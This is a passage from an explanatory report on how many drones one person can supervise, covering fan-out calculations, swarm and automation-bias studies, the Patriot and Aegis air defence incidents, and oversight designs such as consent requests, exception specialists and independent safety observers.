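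Aerospace America reported that researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center, working with the Florida Institute of Technology, flew five drones at once, but each supervisor monitored only one. The researchers then simulated supervising several aircraft and showed operators still pictures of a display with ten. The operators worried that ten would spread their attention too thinly, and the researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new display.

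Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who attended the researchers' talk, said they had "indicated firmly that more than four aircraft would be problematic". This is weak evidence for a limit of four, because it is her account of the talk and the opinions about ten aircraft came from people looking at a mock-up. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the number of aircraft one person can supervise depends on the operator's tasks and that the results may not apply to every kind of drone.

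### One person and 100 robots

The largest number comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme that tested swarms of air and ground robots at US Army urban training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) measured the workload of two swarm commanders during the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

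A commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the robots on a three-dimensional model of the town. Before a mission, the team wrote a plan in phases. The commander started each phase and then gave further orders, such as telling a group to survey a building. Software could choose which robots to send, and each robot planned its own route. A drone disabled by a simulated enemy flew back to the launch area on its own. The commander therefore spent most of the time directing groups rather than watching 100 separate aircraft.

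Sensors tracked the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm used these measurements to estimate workload every five seconds. About 3% of the 12,181 estimates indicated overload, and most of these came from a few shifts. On 16 November, a commander launched a plan for 91 physical robots in front of visitors, and 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes indicated overload. After most of the visitors left, the team added 30 virtual robots, and the commander used 103 different robots during the rest of the shift, though not necessarily all at once.

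The longest overload on that shift lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds. It happened while the commander was trying to work out how many robots were still active, how many the enemy had disabled and how many drones needed new batteries. An operator would have to answer similar questions about a delivery fleet after a shared fault.

The 3% figure is uncertain. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated the commander's visual workload using an average from a model of another task. This gap is important because one commander considered visual work the largest part of the load. The noise meter also failed repeatedly. Some estimates may have been too high, since stress appears to have raised those for physical workload on 16 November. The commanders rated their own workload at 33 out of 100 on average, compared with the algorithm's 47.

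Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years. Other people watched the robots for safety, changed batteries and ran the computer that passed on the orders. At its largest, the swarm had 200 robots, 60 of them virtual, and the two commanders ran it together. The study is good evidence that an expert with a capable support team can direct about 100 robots through a mission, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary operator would notice ten of them making the same mistake.

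In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams linked the result to delivery drones and said that deploying them at scale makes business sense. Delivery is simpler in some ways because nobody is trying to disable the drones. But a swarm can lose many robots and still complete its mission, whereas a delivery company can't accept a drone falling on a street.

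### Fleets that change size

Most of these experiments kept the number of aircraft fixed during a session, but real operators may gain or lose several at once. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to such changes. Its 34 online participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants had to report its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

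Adding or removing two to four drones between clips made no consistent difference to accuracy, but it affected how hard the task felt. For example, watching 10 drones tended to feel easier after a clip with 8 than after one with 12. Hunt and colleagues suggest that small increases let people adjust gradually, while some of the strain of watching a larger group remains after a small decrease. With changes of eight or more, accuracy fell after an increase and improved after a decrease, and the differences in perceived workload faded.

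This could matter when one operator takes over a colleague's drones during an emergency, because eight extra drones might make the operator less accurate when accuracy matters most. But the participants had only brief training, and software would normally report a missing drone, as Hunt and colleagues acknowledge. I see the result as a reason to test handovers with real operators rather than as a guide to how many drones to transfer.

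### Why the numbers differ

The fan-out formula helps explain the range. In the example, doubling how often each drone needs help cuts fan-out from 40 to 20. If each call takes a minute instead of 15 seconds, fan-out falls to 10. Both changes together would reduce it to 5, even with an equally skilled operator.

Task differences probably explain most of the gap between Porat and colleagues' 15 drones and the three that most of their operators could not manage. Checking a drone's health takes a few seconds if the display is clear, while following a vehicle through a town requires almost continuous attention. The OFFSET commanders saved time by giving one order to a whole group. Adding a robot to a group may create very little extra work as long as every robot in it behaves as expected.

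Reliability affects both times in the formula, because an unreliable drone needs attention more often and its operator may spend longer checking what it reports. In research that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed, less reliable software reduced both trust and performance, especially as the number of vehicles increased. Performance still fell as workload rose, even when the software was perfectly reliable. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that much of the earlier research used ground robots, which must get past kerbs and other barriers that drones can often fly over. Results from those robots could therefore underestimate how many drones a person can handle.

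The definition of success matters just as much, because neglect time ends when performance falls below a level that someone has chosen as acceptable. An operator can leave a drone alone for longer if it may circle for an extra three minutes than if it must move on immediately. Monk and colleagues' figure of five aircraft meets a standard of safe separation but might not meet one of efficiency. None of the main studies measured whether operators could recognise a fault that affected the whole fleet, so a high number of aircraft in any of them is little evidence that operators could.

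A company applying to have each operator supervise more drones should tell the regulator how often each drone needs help, how long the operator takes to provide it, and what happens to the drones that have to wait.

### When every drone calls at once

Fan-out works reasonably well when drones have separate problems, because their calls are then usually spread out. A shared fault can make them all call together. If all 20 drones in the example need help at the same moment and the operator handles them one at a time, the last one waits

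$$(20 - 1) \times 15 = 285 \text{ seconds}$$

or 4 minutes and 45 seconds. The average wait is about 2 minutes and 20 seconds, more than 20 times as long as when calls come at random. A drone flying at Wing's cruising speed would travel about 4.7 miles before the operator got to the last call.

This problem can also occur when the calls are spread out. If they came at equal intervals over about two minutes, perhaps as a band of rain crossed the city, the last drone would still wait nearly three minutes. The operator could avoid a queue only if the calls came at least 15 seconds apart.

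Fifteen seconds per call may also be too short for an unfamiliar fault. If each call took one minute, the last drone would wait 19 minutes, which is longer than a round trip to the edge of the service area. The operators in Porat and colleagues' study needed much longer than a minute to find the source of many faults, even with graphs.

More automation can make the queue worse. If better software doubled the time between calls to 20 minutes, fan-out would rise from 40 to 80. A company that used this improvement to give each operator 80 drones would keep the operator just as busy on an ordinary day. But if all 80 called at once, the last would wait 19 minutes and 45 seconds, compared with 9 minutes and 45 seconds in a fleet of 40. In general, when a fleet is as large as its fan-out allows, the last drone waits for a full neglect time:

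$$(\text{fan-out} - 1) \times IT = NT$$

Even an operator who was idle when the fault appeared would need 4 minutes and 45 seconds to reach the last of 20 drones. To shorten that wait, the company has to assign fewer drones to each operator, have more operators ready to help immediately, or make each call quicker to resolve.

A command to the whole fleet could be much faster. If the operator dealt with three drones individually, realised that they had the same fault and spent another 15 seconds sending all the others home, the last drone would receive its instructions after a minute. This works only if the operator recognises the pattern and the same command is safe for every drone. In Melbourne, every drone that was still connected received the command to hold position, but their motors were too weak to do so in the wind.

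None of these experiments gave every vehicle the same fault and measured how long the operator took to recognise it. Cummings and Mitchell assumed that their vehicles were independent, and in Hunt and colleagues' clips only one drone disappeared at a time. Monk and colleagues came closest, with conflicts that affected two aircraft at once. Pilots took about 30 seconds to respond for the aircraft they weren't already looking at, compared with 15 seconds when only that aircraft was in trouble. Some didn't notice the second conflict until it became more serious and set off another alarm. If two alerts can double a trained pilot's response time, the pilot seems unlikely to handle 20 as well as fan-out suggests, although we can't tell from this experiment how much worse the response would be.

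During OFFSET, a real failure affected all the robots at once, but it wasn't a planned test of supervision. On 17 November, the mobile network connecting the robots to the control system failed repeatedly during the first hour and a half of a shift. Each time the network restarted, the team had to restart every robot too. The failure kept the robots on the ground at first, so the commander didn't have to handle dozens of disconnected drones in flight.

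A shared fault can also produce no calls at all. Suppose an update makes all 20 drones overconfident in their view of the ground, and each now calls for help half as often. If the company measures neglect time by how often the drones call, its estimate of fan-out will rise from 40 to 80. The operator will seem to have time for more drones, but some of the existing drones' mistakes no longer trigger calls.

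## Why supervisors accept wrong outputs

An operator with few drones and plenty of time can still let a wrong output through. Suppose the example fleet's vision model mistakes fine rain for clear air, the software launches deliveries into the rain, and the operator lets them go. There are at least four possible explanations:

- Automation bias: the operator saw rain on the weather radar but believed the drones.
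- Automation complacency: the radar showed rain, but the operator had stopped checking it because the drones had been right all month.
- Loss of awareness outside the control loop: the operator saw the rain but no longer knew how the software was supposed to respond to it, so the launches didn't look wrong.
- A display fed by the same faulty sensor: the radar was down, and the only weather information on the screen came from the drones' own vision model.

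Although an investigator would find twenty drones in the rain and an idle operator in every case, the remedies differ. Telling operators to pay more attention might reduce complacency but would not address the problem with the shared sensor.

Automation bias and complacency are easy to confuse. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice. A single fault can produce both wrong and missing advice, since a drone that misreads rain will report clear air and raise no rain alert.

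### Following a wrong answer

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's work with search drones provides some of the most relevant evidence on automation bias. After improving their display, they showed 90-second mission recordings to 78 crowd workers and to seven people with drone experience, including licensed pilots and developers. In one recording, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to track it. Five of the seven people with drone experience believed that a person was there. The crowd workers got only 23% of the mission's status right, compared with 62.5% in a recording where the drone had correctly detected mist.

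In the recording with the false person, 81% of the crowd workers checked the video or said they wanted to, so a failure to look doesn't fully explain the mistakes. The picture was hard to read, and most of the complaints about recognising objects on video concerned this recording. Some participants may have accepted the drone's output because they couldn't tell from the video whether it was right, which is a more reasonable mistake than ignoring clear evidence.

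Agrawal and Cleland-Huang concluded that explanations made automation bias worse. Their results don't quite establish this, because every version of the display included some explanation. The results do suggest that people check less thoroughly when several events happen at once. When two drones reported events at the same time, only about 20% of the crowd workers looked at both video streams.

Whether supervisors accept a wrong output also depends on when they see it. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a US Army Research Laboratory review by Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), describes experiments with a device that recognised targets. People who made their own decision before seeing the device's answer tended to stick with it, even when the device was more accurate. When the answer appeared together with the scene, people tended to rely on the device too much. Most fleet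 displays likewise show operators the picture with the software's label already on it.

In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell looked for automation bias in an experiment with four simulated attack drones. Participants sometimes received a chat message that a target was no longer on the list. Anyone who missed or forgot the message could let a drone destroy the wrong target. Participants destroyed seven wrong targets in the busy sessions and one in the quiet ones.

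Participants using management by exception destroyed more wrong targets than those who had a timeline display and fired the weapons themselves. The management-by-exception group also understood the current situation better, probably because they had less to do. Cummings and Mitchell interpreted the extra errors as evidence of automation bias, since this group had time to check the list and apparently didn't.

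This evidence is weak because the difference between versions of the software was not statistically significant and there were only eight wrong strikes in all. Automation bias also can't explain why participants with the plainest display, who fired every weapon themselves, destroyed more wrong targets than those with the timeline. The effect of being busy is better supported, though that evidence also comes from just 12 people.

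*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a much larger study, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject the algorithm's advice. Those with a little more tended to over-rely on it, and this over-reliance levelled off among people with the most.

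If operators follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make them worse at supervising than no course. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time, so they didn't show that individuals follow this pattern as they learn. Their participants also answered before seeing the advice, and in the target-recognition experiments, answering first made people rely on the machine less. The survey may therefore understate how much people would defer to the software if a display showed its answer immediately.

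Military training might help. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone than the public to over-reliance and to unwarranted distrust. It isn't clear whether their training caused this, because West Point selects its students and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The survey also took a median of only 12 minutes, so it is weak evidence of how supervisors would perform in the eighth hour of a shift.

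### Ceasing to check

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on complacency, which tested what happens when an automated monitor behaves the same way for a long time. Forty people flew a simple computer simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and participants were supposed to catch those themselves.

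For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions it had missed. When participants only had to monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently regardless of how the routine behaved.

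The second result suggests that complacency mostly depends on how people divide their attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, also found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one. An operator who has to answer calls from other drones will reasonably spend less time monitoring the system that hasn't needed help. This saves time on nearly every shift, but it causes the operator to miss a fault when one occurs.

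The constant routine is also a fairly good analogy for a connected fleet. The performance of twenty pilots varies from day to day, and each visible mistake reminds a supervisor to check the other pilots, but a fleet running identical software provides far fewer of these reminders. The analogy is imperfect because participants in the experiment looked for malfunctions that the routine had missed at various times, while a fleet's operator may have to find one error that is present all day.

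An operator can also keep watching the automation and still lose track of what it is doing. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which pilots monitoring an automated flight plan noticed about 30% of the changes that should have made them revise it. In another, pilots noticed one of 32 unexpected changes in an automated system's mode, which determines how the system will respond to the next event. An operator who doesn't know the mode can read every number on the screen correctly and still be wrong about what the system will do next.

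This becomes dangerous when the automation suddenly hands control back. In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, the autopilot switched itself off, and the crew then stalled the aircraft. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that a flurry of warnings made it very hard for the pilots to recognise what was happening. It adds that routine automation may also have left them with too little practice.

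A supervisor of 20 delivery drones would probably be worse off than those pilots in one respect, because the pilots knew which aircraft needed attention. But automation doesn't always reduce awareness. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the participants who used management by exception understood the present situation best, although they were no better at predicting what would happen next.

### Why a repeated error looks normal

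Operators often spot a faulty drone because it differs from the others, as when one reports clear air and 19 report rain. If a bad update makes all 20 report clear air while it is raining, the screen looks just as it does on a clear day, and each drone seems to confirm the others. The error is also consistent over time, so an operator who starts work after the update may learn to treat its effects as normal.

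The UK Post Office scandal shows how badly people can misread a repeated error. A faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. Theft might plausibly have explained the missing money at one branch. As Kahn and colleagues point out, accepting the system's output for all of them meant believing that hundreds of postmasters were involved in theft and fraud. The repetition should have counted heavily against the system, but to recognize this, someone had to consider the cases together and think the system could be wrong.

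A simple model shows how much protection an operator loses by treating a repeated error as settled. Suppose each look at a wrong output has a 0.3 chance of catching it, which happens to be close to the share of changes that pilots noticed in the flight-plan experiment. If the operator takes five looks and judges each one afresh, the chance of catching the error at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^5 \approx 0.83$$

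or 83%. But suppose that accepting the output the first time settles the matter, so the operator accepts it on every later look too. The chance then stays at 30%, however many looks there are.

Real operators are probably somewhere in between. If there is a probability $s$ that the first acceptance settles all the later ones, then

$$P(\text{caught}) = 0.3 + 0.7\,(1-s)\,(1-0.7^4)$$

With $s = 0.5$, the operator catches the error 57% of the time.

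A connected fleet gives the operator many chances to notice the same fault. If the 20 example drones all make the same mistake and the operator judges each one independently, the chance of catching it is 99.9%. If accepting the first drone's output leads the operator to accept the rest, the chance is 30%, the same as for a single drone. An organisation that assumed independence in the second case would wrongly conclude that its operator was almost certain to notice a fault affecting the whole fleet.

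How operators judge outputs also affects when they catch a fault. An operator who judges each output afresh will let through an average of about two bad outputs before catching the fault, so a fault that has already passed several checks may still be caught soon. An operator who sticks with their first judgment will catch it on the first look or not at all, unless something such as a crash, a complaint or a conflicting reading gives them a reason to reconsider.

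Whether a second operator helps depends on why the first one misses errors. The first operator might have only a 30% chance of catching an error because they have already made up their mind. A colleague who hasn't heard their verdict would then raise the chance of a catch to 51%. But the chance could also be 30% because the evidence is visible on the display only 30% of the time, perhaps when the drone's camera happens to film drops on its own housing. In that case, a second person at the same display adds nothing. An organisation with a low catch rate therefore needs to find out which problem it has before hiring anyone.

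### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air defence systems that can detect an incoming aircraft or missile by radar, classify it as hostile or not, and fire at it. Both have a mode in which a person must start the engagement, and another in which the system fires unless someone stops it. Kahn and colleagues compare them because the systems are very similar but the two services have used them very differently.

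During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air defense system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, it was in semi-automatic mode, so a crew member had to confirm the engagement. The system presented a misidentified track as a threat, and a person approved the shot. Formally, this was management by consent, which is supposed to prevent such errors from leading to an engagement.

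The crew had little independent evidence. Patriot's automatic identification uses a track's location, speed, electronic emissions and reply to a radio signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself. A crew member who identifies a track manually uses the same four things, perhaps weighing them differently, so if the radar track is wrong or a friendly aircraft's reply doesn't get through, the manual check starts with the same bad information. Horowitz and Kahn note that failures in Patriot's tracking and identification systems contributed to both fatal accidents, so too much trust in the machine was probably not the only reason the crews accepted its outputs.

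The Army had also encouraged Patriot crews to trust the system. Its 2002 guidance made the fully automatic mode the default, partly because ballistic missiles leave little time to decide. Critics said the training emphasised "rote drills" over judgment, and Patriot's good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War probably added to the crews' confidence. A 2005 Defense Science Board review blamed a series of human and machine failures, including displays, software and operating rules that didn't suit the mission. A later researcher concluded that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained operators is in practice fully automatic.

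The Navy put more weight on human decisions. Several qualified sailors help identify a radar track, and they can do this manually even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the identification equipment might be malfunctioning and told crews to get as many air units as possible onto an unidentified contact. This is a more independent check than rereading the same radar data, because another crew might see the aircraft directly.

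The manual required the crew to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came back. Even a crew that completely distrusted the equipment could therefore end up treating a missing reply as evidence of hostility.

The Navy's approach didn't prevent a worse disaster on 3 July 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. Accepting the system's output would have saved everyone on board the airliner. The crew were fighting Iranian ships, had received warnings of an attack that weekend, and knew that an Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark the year before.

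Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisations can build a bias into the way people use a system, and that neither approach is safe in itself. The first conclusion seems right, but we can't tell from these cases how much difference the organisations made, because the accidents happened 15 years apart in different kinds of fighting. The Navy manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it isn't evidence of what that crew had learned. As with the civil drone accidents, the record also leaves out the errors that crews caught.

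For drones, the more useful lesson may be about what the human could check. A commander who approves a strike from the software's label, map position and confidence value is in much the same position as the Patriot crews, while the Swarm Forge commanders who rejected the white pickups had more information to check.

### Too little trust and too many alarms

An operator can also be wrong to overrule the software. Researchers call the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable "algorithm aversion". In one experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, 84% of participants tended to underuse an automated aid even though they knew it detected targets better than they did. They apparently wanted to keep control of the decision, so reminding them of the aid's accuracy might not have helped.

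People also stop using a good aid if its few mistakes are obvious. An operator who sees a drone fail to recognise a truck in an open field may discount everything else it reports, even if the drone is much better than a person at finding trucks under trees. A mistake on an easy case is a good reason to doubt a human colleague, but a weaker reason to doubt a vision model, whose easy and hard cases can be quite different from ours.

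Researchers distinguish between compliance, which means acting when a warning sounds, and reliance, which means assuming all is well when none does. *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006) reported two experiments in which participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the drone's systems. False alarms mainly reduced compliance, while missed faults mainly reduced reliance. Other studies in Chen and colleagues' review found that false alarms could reduce both, because people came to trust the whole system less.

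Jackson, Sato and colleagues tested whether people respond differently to false alarms and silent failures because false alarms are more noticeable. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (*Human Factors*, February 2026), 68 participants did a simulated drone collision-avoidance task with an aid that tended either to miss conflicts or to raise false alarms. Even when both kinds of error were equally noticeable, participants complied more with the aid that missed conflicts and relied more on the silence of the one that raised false alarms.

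Their trust in the aid fell by a similar amount in both cases. An organisation that only asks operators how much they trust the software could therefore get the same answer from one who is about to ignore a real warning and one who is checking everything twice. To tell them apart, it would need to watch what they do. The simulation involved collision warnings, though, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a warning about the whole fleet.

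Ignoring warnings can be reasonable when most of them are false. Suppose a new alarm catches 90% of bad flights and wrongly goes off on 1% of good ones, and one flight in 1,000 is bad. In the example fleet, which launches about 90 flights an hour, the alarm would go off falsely nearly once an hour and correctly about once every 12 hours, so only one alarm in 12 would be real. An operator who investigates every alarm for a week will learn to expect a false one nearly every time.

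Making the alarm less sensitive would reduce these interruptions but miss more bad flights. There may be a better option, because some alarms that need no response do less damage to trust. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which legitimate alarms that required no action made people more likely to comply with later warnings. A warning about a real patch of rain that the drone then avoids might have this effect, since the operator can see what triggered the warning.

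The review also reports that, in an analysis of earlier experiments, people did worse with an aid that was less than about 70% reliable than with no aid. This figure would be a poor certification standard for a drone, because it is an average over particular laboratory tasks and because a weapon that is right 71% of the time is not good enough, even if it helps its operator.

### When a supervisor is worth having

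Chen and colleagues propose that an operator should intervene when the operator's own decision is more likely to be correct than the machine's. This rule is a good starting point, but it leaves out how serious each mistake would be. An operator who thinks there is a 10% chance that rain will bring a drone down should probably cancel the delivery, even though the launch would most likely turn out fine.

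The same reasoning applies to having a supervisor at all. Let $p$ be the chance that a decision by the software is wrong, $c$ the share of wrong decisions that the supervisor catches, and $L$ the loss that each catch prevents. Let $f$ be the share of good decisions that the supervisor wrongly overrides, $K$ the cost of each needless override, and $S$ the cost of supervision per decision, including wages and delay. The supervisor adds more than they cost if

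$$p\,c\,L > (1-p)\,f\,K + S$$

In an invented example for the delivery fleet, one launch in 1,000 is bad, and each bad launch costs $5,000. The operator catches 30% of the bad launches and needlessly cancels one good launch in 1,000, at $10 each. Over 10,000 launches, the operator prevents $15,000 in losses and wastes about $100. The net saving is $1.49 per launch, or about $134 an hour at 90 launches an hour, which should easily cover the operator's wage.

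If the bad launches come from a shared fault and the operator catches only 3% of them, the benefit falls to about $13 an hour, which probably wouldn't cover the wage. The operator may still be worth employing for other reasons, such as answering calls from individual drones, but the company shouldn't rely on the operator for protection against that fault.

A needless override in parcel delivery usually means a late parcel, but with weapons it can kill. The Vincennes crew had the power to replace a correct identification with a wrong one and fire, and their mistaken override killed nearly 300 people. A supervisor who can only refuse a strike can do less harm, at least when attacking. In air defence, refusing to fire at a real missile can also be fatal.

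To show that a supervisor is worth having, an organisation would need to compare how the software performs with and without the supervisor on the same missions. Some missions would have to contain errors that the testers know about and the supervisor doesn't, including errors that every drone repeats. The testers would then count both the errors caught and the needless overrides, because a supervisor who caught every error by cancelling half the flights would look excellent on catches alone. Testing the supervisor without the software's answer would also help show whether any failure comes from deferring to the software or from lacking the evidence.

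None of the experiments described here did all of this, and a small trial would measure the catch rate too imprecisely. If an operator catches 3 of 10 errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%. If the operator catches 30 of 100, the range narrows to about 21% to 40%. The example fleet would need some 100,000 launches to produce 100 errors naturally, so organisations may have to plant faults in training or simulation.

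Those 100 errors also need to come from many different faults. If one bad update causes all of them, and the operator accepts the rest because they accepted the first, the trial has tested the operator's judgment only once.

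## Oversight designs that keep a person able to judge

Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026) write in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* that an operating organisation can use human judgment to set limits before a flight, supervise it in real time, or review it afterwards. They think missions with severe consequences should ideally have real-time supervision. But a person watching 20 drones live may have too little time or evidence to judge any of them, so most oversight designs either change what that person sees or involve someone else.

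### Consent for consequential steps

The main objection to management by consent is that approval soon becomes routine. If every launch needs approval, the operator of the 20-drone fleet gets a request about every 40 seconds. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a literature review on people who work with drone swarms, Longo (2026) warns that requiring a human in the loop can encourage "rubber-stamping" and shift responsibility from designers and institutions to front-line staff.

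One answer is to ask the operator for consent less often. Longo argues that people should control a mission's purpose, its limits and any morally significant classifications, while the drones navigate, map and search on their own. In a delivery fleet, the drones might need consent to fly with a new software version for the first time, to resume after an unexplained crash, or to launch in winds close to the limit. If 2% of flights needed consent, the operator would get fewer than two requests an hour and could spend several minutes on each. In an attack, consent should cover the choice of target, the strike and any later switch to another target, because nobody can undo a strike.

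Each request should include the proposed action, the reason for asking, and some evidence that doesn't come from the drone. The Swarm Forge trial, in which commanders rejected the white pickups, partly supports this design, but it doesn't show how well people judge a bad request that looks reasonable.

When drones need a person's consent to launch, the weak point is the rule that triggers the request. If the drones' vision model mistakes fine rain for clear air, a rule requiring consent for launches in rain will not trigger a request. It would be safer to base the trigger on a separate weather service or the date of the last software update.

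*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) proposes giving the person a choice of plans instead of a yes-or-no question. In its example, a fighter pilot is directing eight drones against an airfield when an anti-aircraft missile system appears near the runway. The planning software lowers its estimate of the current plan's success and shows two alternatives beside it. One might complete more tasks, while the other risks fewer drones. Grey icons mark aspects of a plan that are as they should be, yellow icons mark moderate problems, and red icons mark serious ones. The pilot can open the details behind any icon.

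Comparing plans probably makes it harder to approve one without thinking. But the same software calculates the figures for every plan, so if it has the wrong location for the missile system, both alternatives may look safe. Earlier simulator studies with airline and drone pilots support the coloured icons, but fighter pilots had not yet evaluated the full interface when Ernst and colleagues described it.

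### Specialists for exceptions

In an m:N team, operators can handle routine cases and pass unusual ones to specialists who have no drones of their own to watch. The specialist decides what to do about that one case while the operator goes back to the rest of the fleet.

Waymo's driverless taxis have a team of this kind. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026. They include a separate event response team for more complex tasks, such as coordinating with emergency services and managing the aftermath of collisions. Only that team could move a stopped vehicle, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, a secondary source, puts the fleet at 3,000 vehicles,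 or about 43 per agent, though the vehicles are unlikely to all be on the road at once.

A tiered team can run a large service on an ordinary day, but emergencies are harder. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that when a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, a police officer got in and drove the car out of the way. Nobody can get into a drone in the air and steer it away.

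Specialists also need an up-to-date view of the scene. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* summarises an article by Missy Cummings, who worked on the fan-out formula. The Axios piece describes a Waymo operator who told a car to turn left because the traffic light looked yellow on the video, when the actual light had already turned red.

Sharing specialists between drone fleets shortens waits much more when a problem affects one fleet than when it affects all of them. Suppose ten fleets of 20 drones have one operator each and share five specialists, and each call takes a minute. If a local storm makes every drone in one fleet call at once, six people can answer, and the last drone waits 3 minutes instead of the 19 it would wait with one operator. If a bad software update makes all 200 drones call at once, 15 people can answer, and the last drone waits 13 minutes.

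Extra staff also reduce the saving that made the fleet attractive. A pilot flying one drone at a time makes about 4.5 deliveries an hour. If each person costs $60 an hour, an invented figure, each delivery costs $13.33 in labor. Having one operator for 20 drones lowers this to 67 cents, and adding the five specialists raises it to $1, so the company keeps about 97% of the saving. But its managers will probably compare $1 with 67 cents, especially if a competitor has no specialists, and a team that spends most days waiting is easy to cut.

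### An independent safety observer

A safety observer looks for signs of a problem across the whole fleet and doesn't answer calls from individual drones. The observer might receive weather radar, a camera view of the launch site, and reports from ground crews, customers and the public. They can decide without needing permission whether to continue flights, hold them on one route, or halt the fleet.

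Longo, drawing on earlier research, lists four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and fitting intentions. A typical operator may meet only some of them. The observer's authority to halt the fleet provides the power, and the separate data should provide the knowledge. Self-control depends partly on rest and workload. Pay can affect intentions, since an observer whose bonus depends on completed deliveries has a reason to hope that a lost signal doesn't indicate a larger problem.

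The case for this role is based on accidents rather than trials. In Tolleson, an observer would have had more than seven minutes to hold the second flight, and the crane operator might have called within that time if a phone number had been published. In Oregon, an observer would have had four minutes at most. In Orlando, someone with a tape measure and the authority to delay the show could have found the setup error before takeoff.

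Independent evidence matters more than a second observer for catching shared faults. Suppose the operator catches 3% of these faults because the display hides most of them. Adding an observer who catches 40% from independent evidence raises the combined rate to about 42%.

The observer can lose that independence without anybody deciding to give it up. For example, a company might save money by buying one weather feed for both the drones and the observer. Cummings warns that people who supervise many vehicles get bored when things are quiet and can be overwhelmed in an emergency. An observer whom managers criticised for the last unnecessary halt will also hesitate before ordering another halt.

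Halting drones in flight can be dangerous, as it was in Melbourne, so it makes sense to separate stopping launches from recalling drones. In parcel delivery, an observer can stop launches on fairly weak evidence and then take more time to decide what to do with the drones already in the air. Police and military fleets have less freedom to do this.

### Displays that compare aircraft

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested a display that shows a whole fleet at once. The operator wears a mixed-reality headset and sees a three-dimensional model of the site, with miniature drones, their routes and the surfaces they have inspected. A flat map and a board listing each drone's status and alerts float beside the model. The operator can fly one drone by hand or redraw its route while the others continue on their own. An early version zoomed in automatically on the selected drone,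 but pilots said they lost track of the wider mission, so the researchers made the zoom gentler.

Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, used the system to inspect five simulated buildings with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The researchers paused each seven-minute session three times, hid the display and asked the pilots what was happening, why some drones had stopped, and what would happen next.

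| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of drone status and safety (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Knowing why drones had stopped (0 to 1) | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

As the fleet grew, the pilots kept a fairly good picture of the mission but lost track of the drones' condition somewhere between 5 and 10 drones. The third row matters most for shared faults, because an operator who doesn't know why several drones have stopped can't tell that they stopped for the same reason. With 15 drones, pilots mostly left the fleet alone and reacted to alerts. One pilot said that 5 would be comfortable, 10 would be "pushing it", and 15 was only for a simulator.

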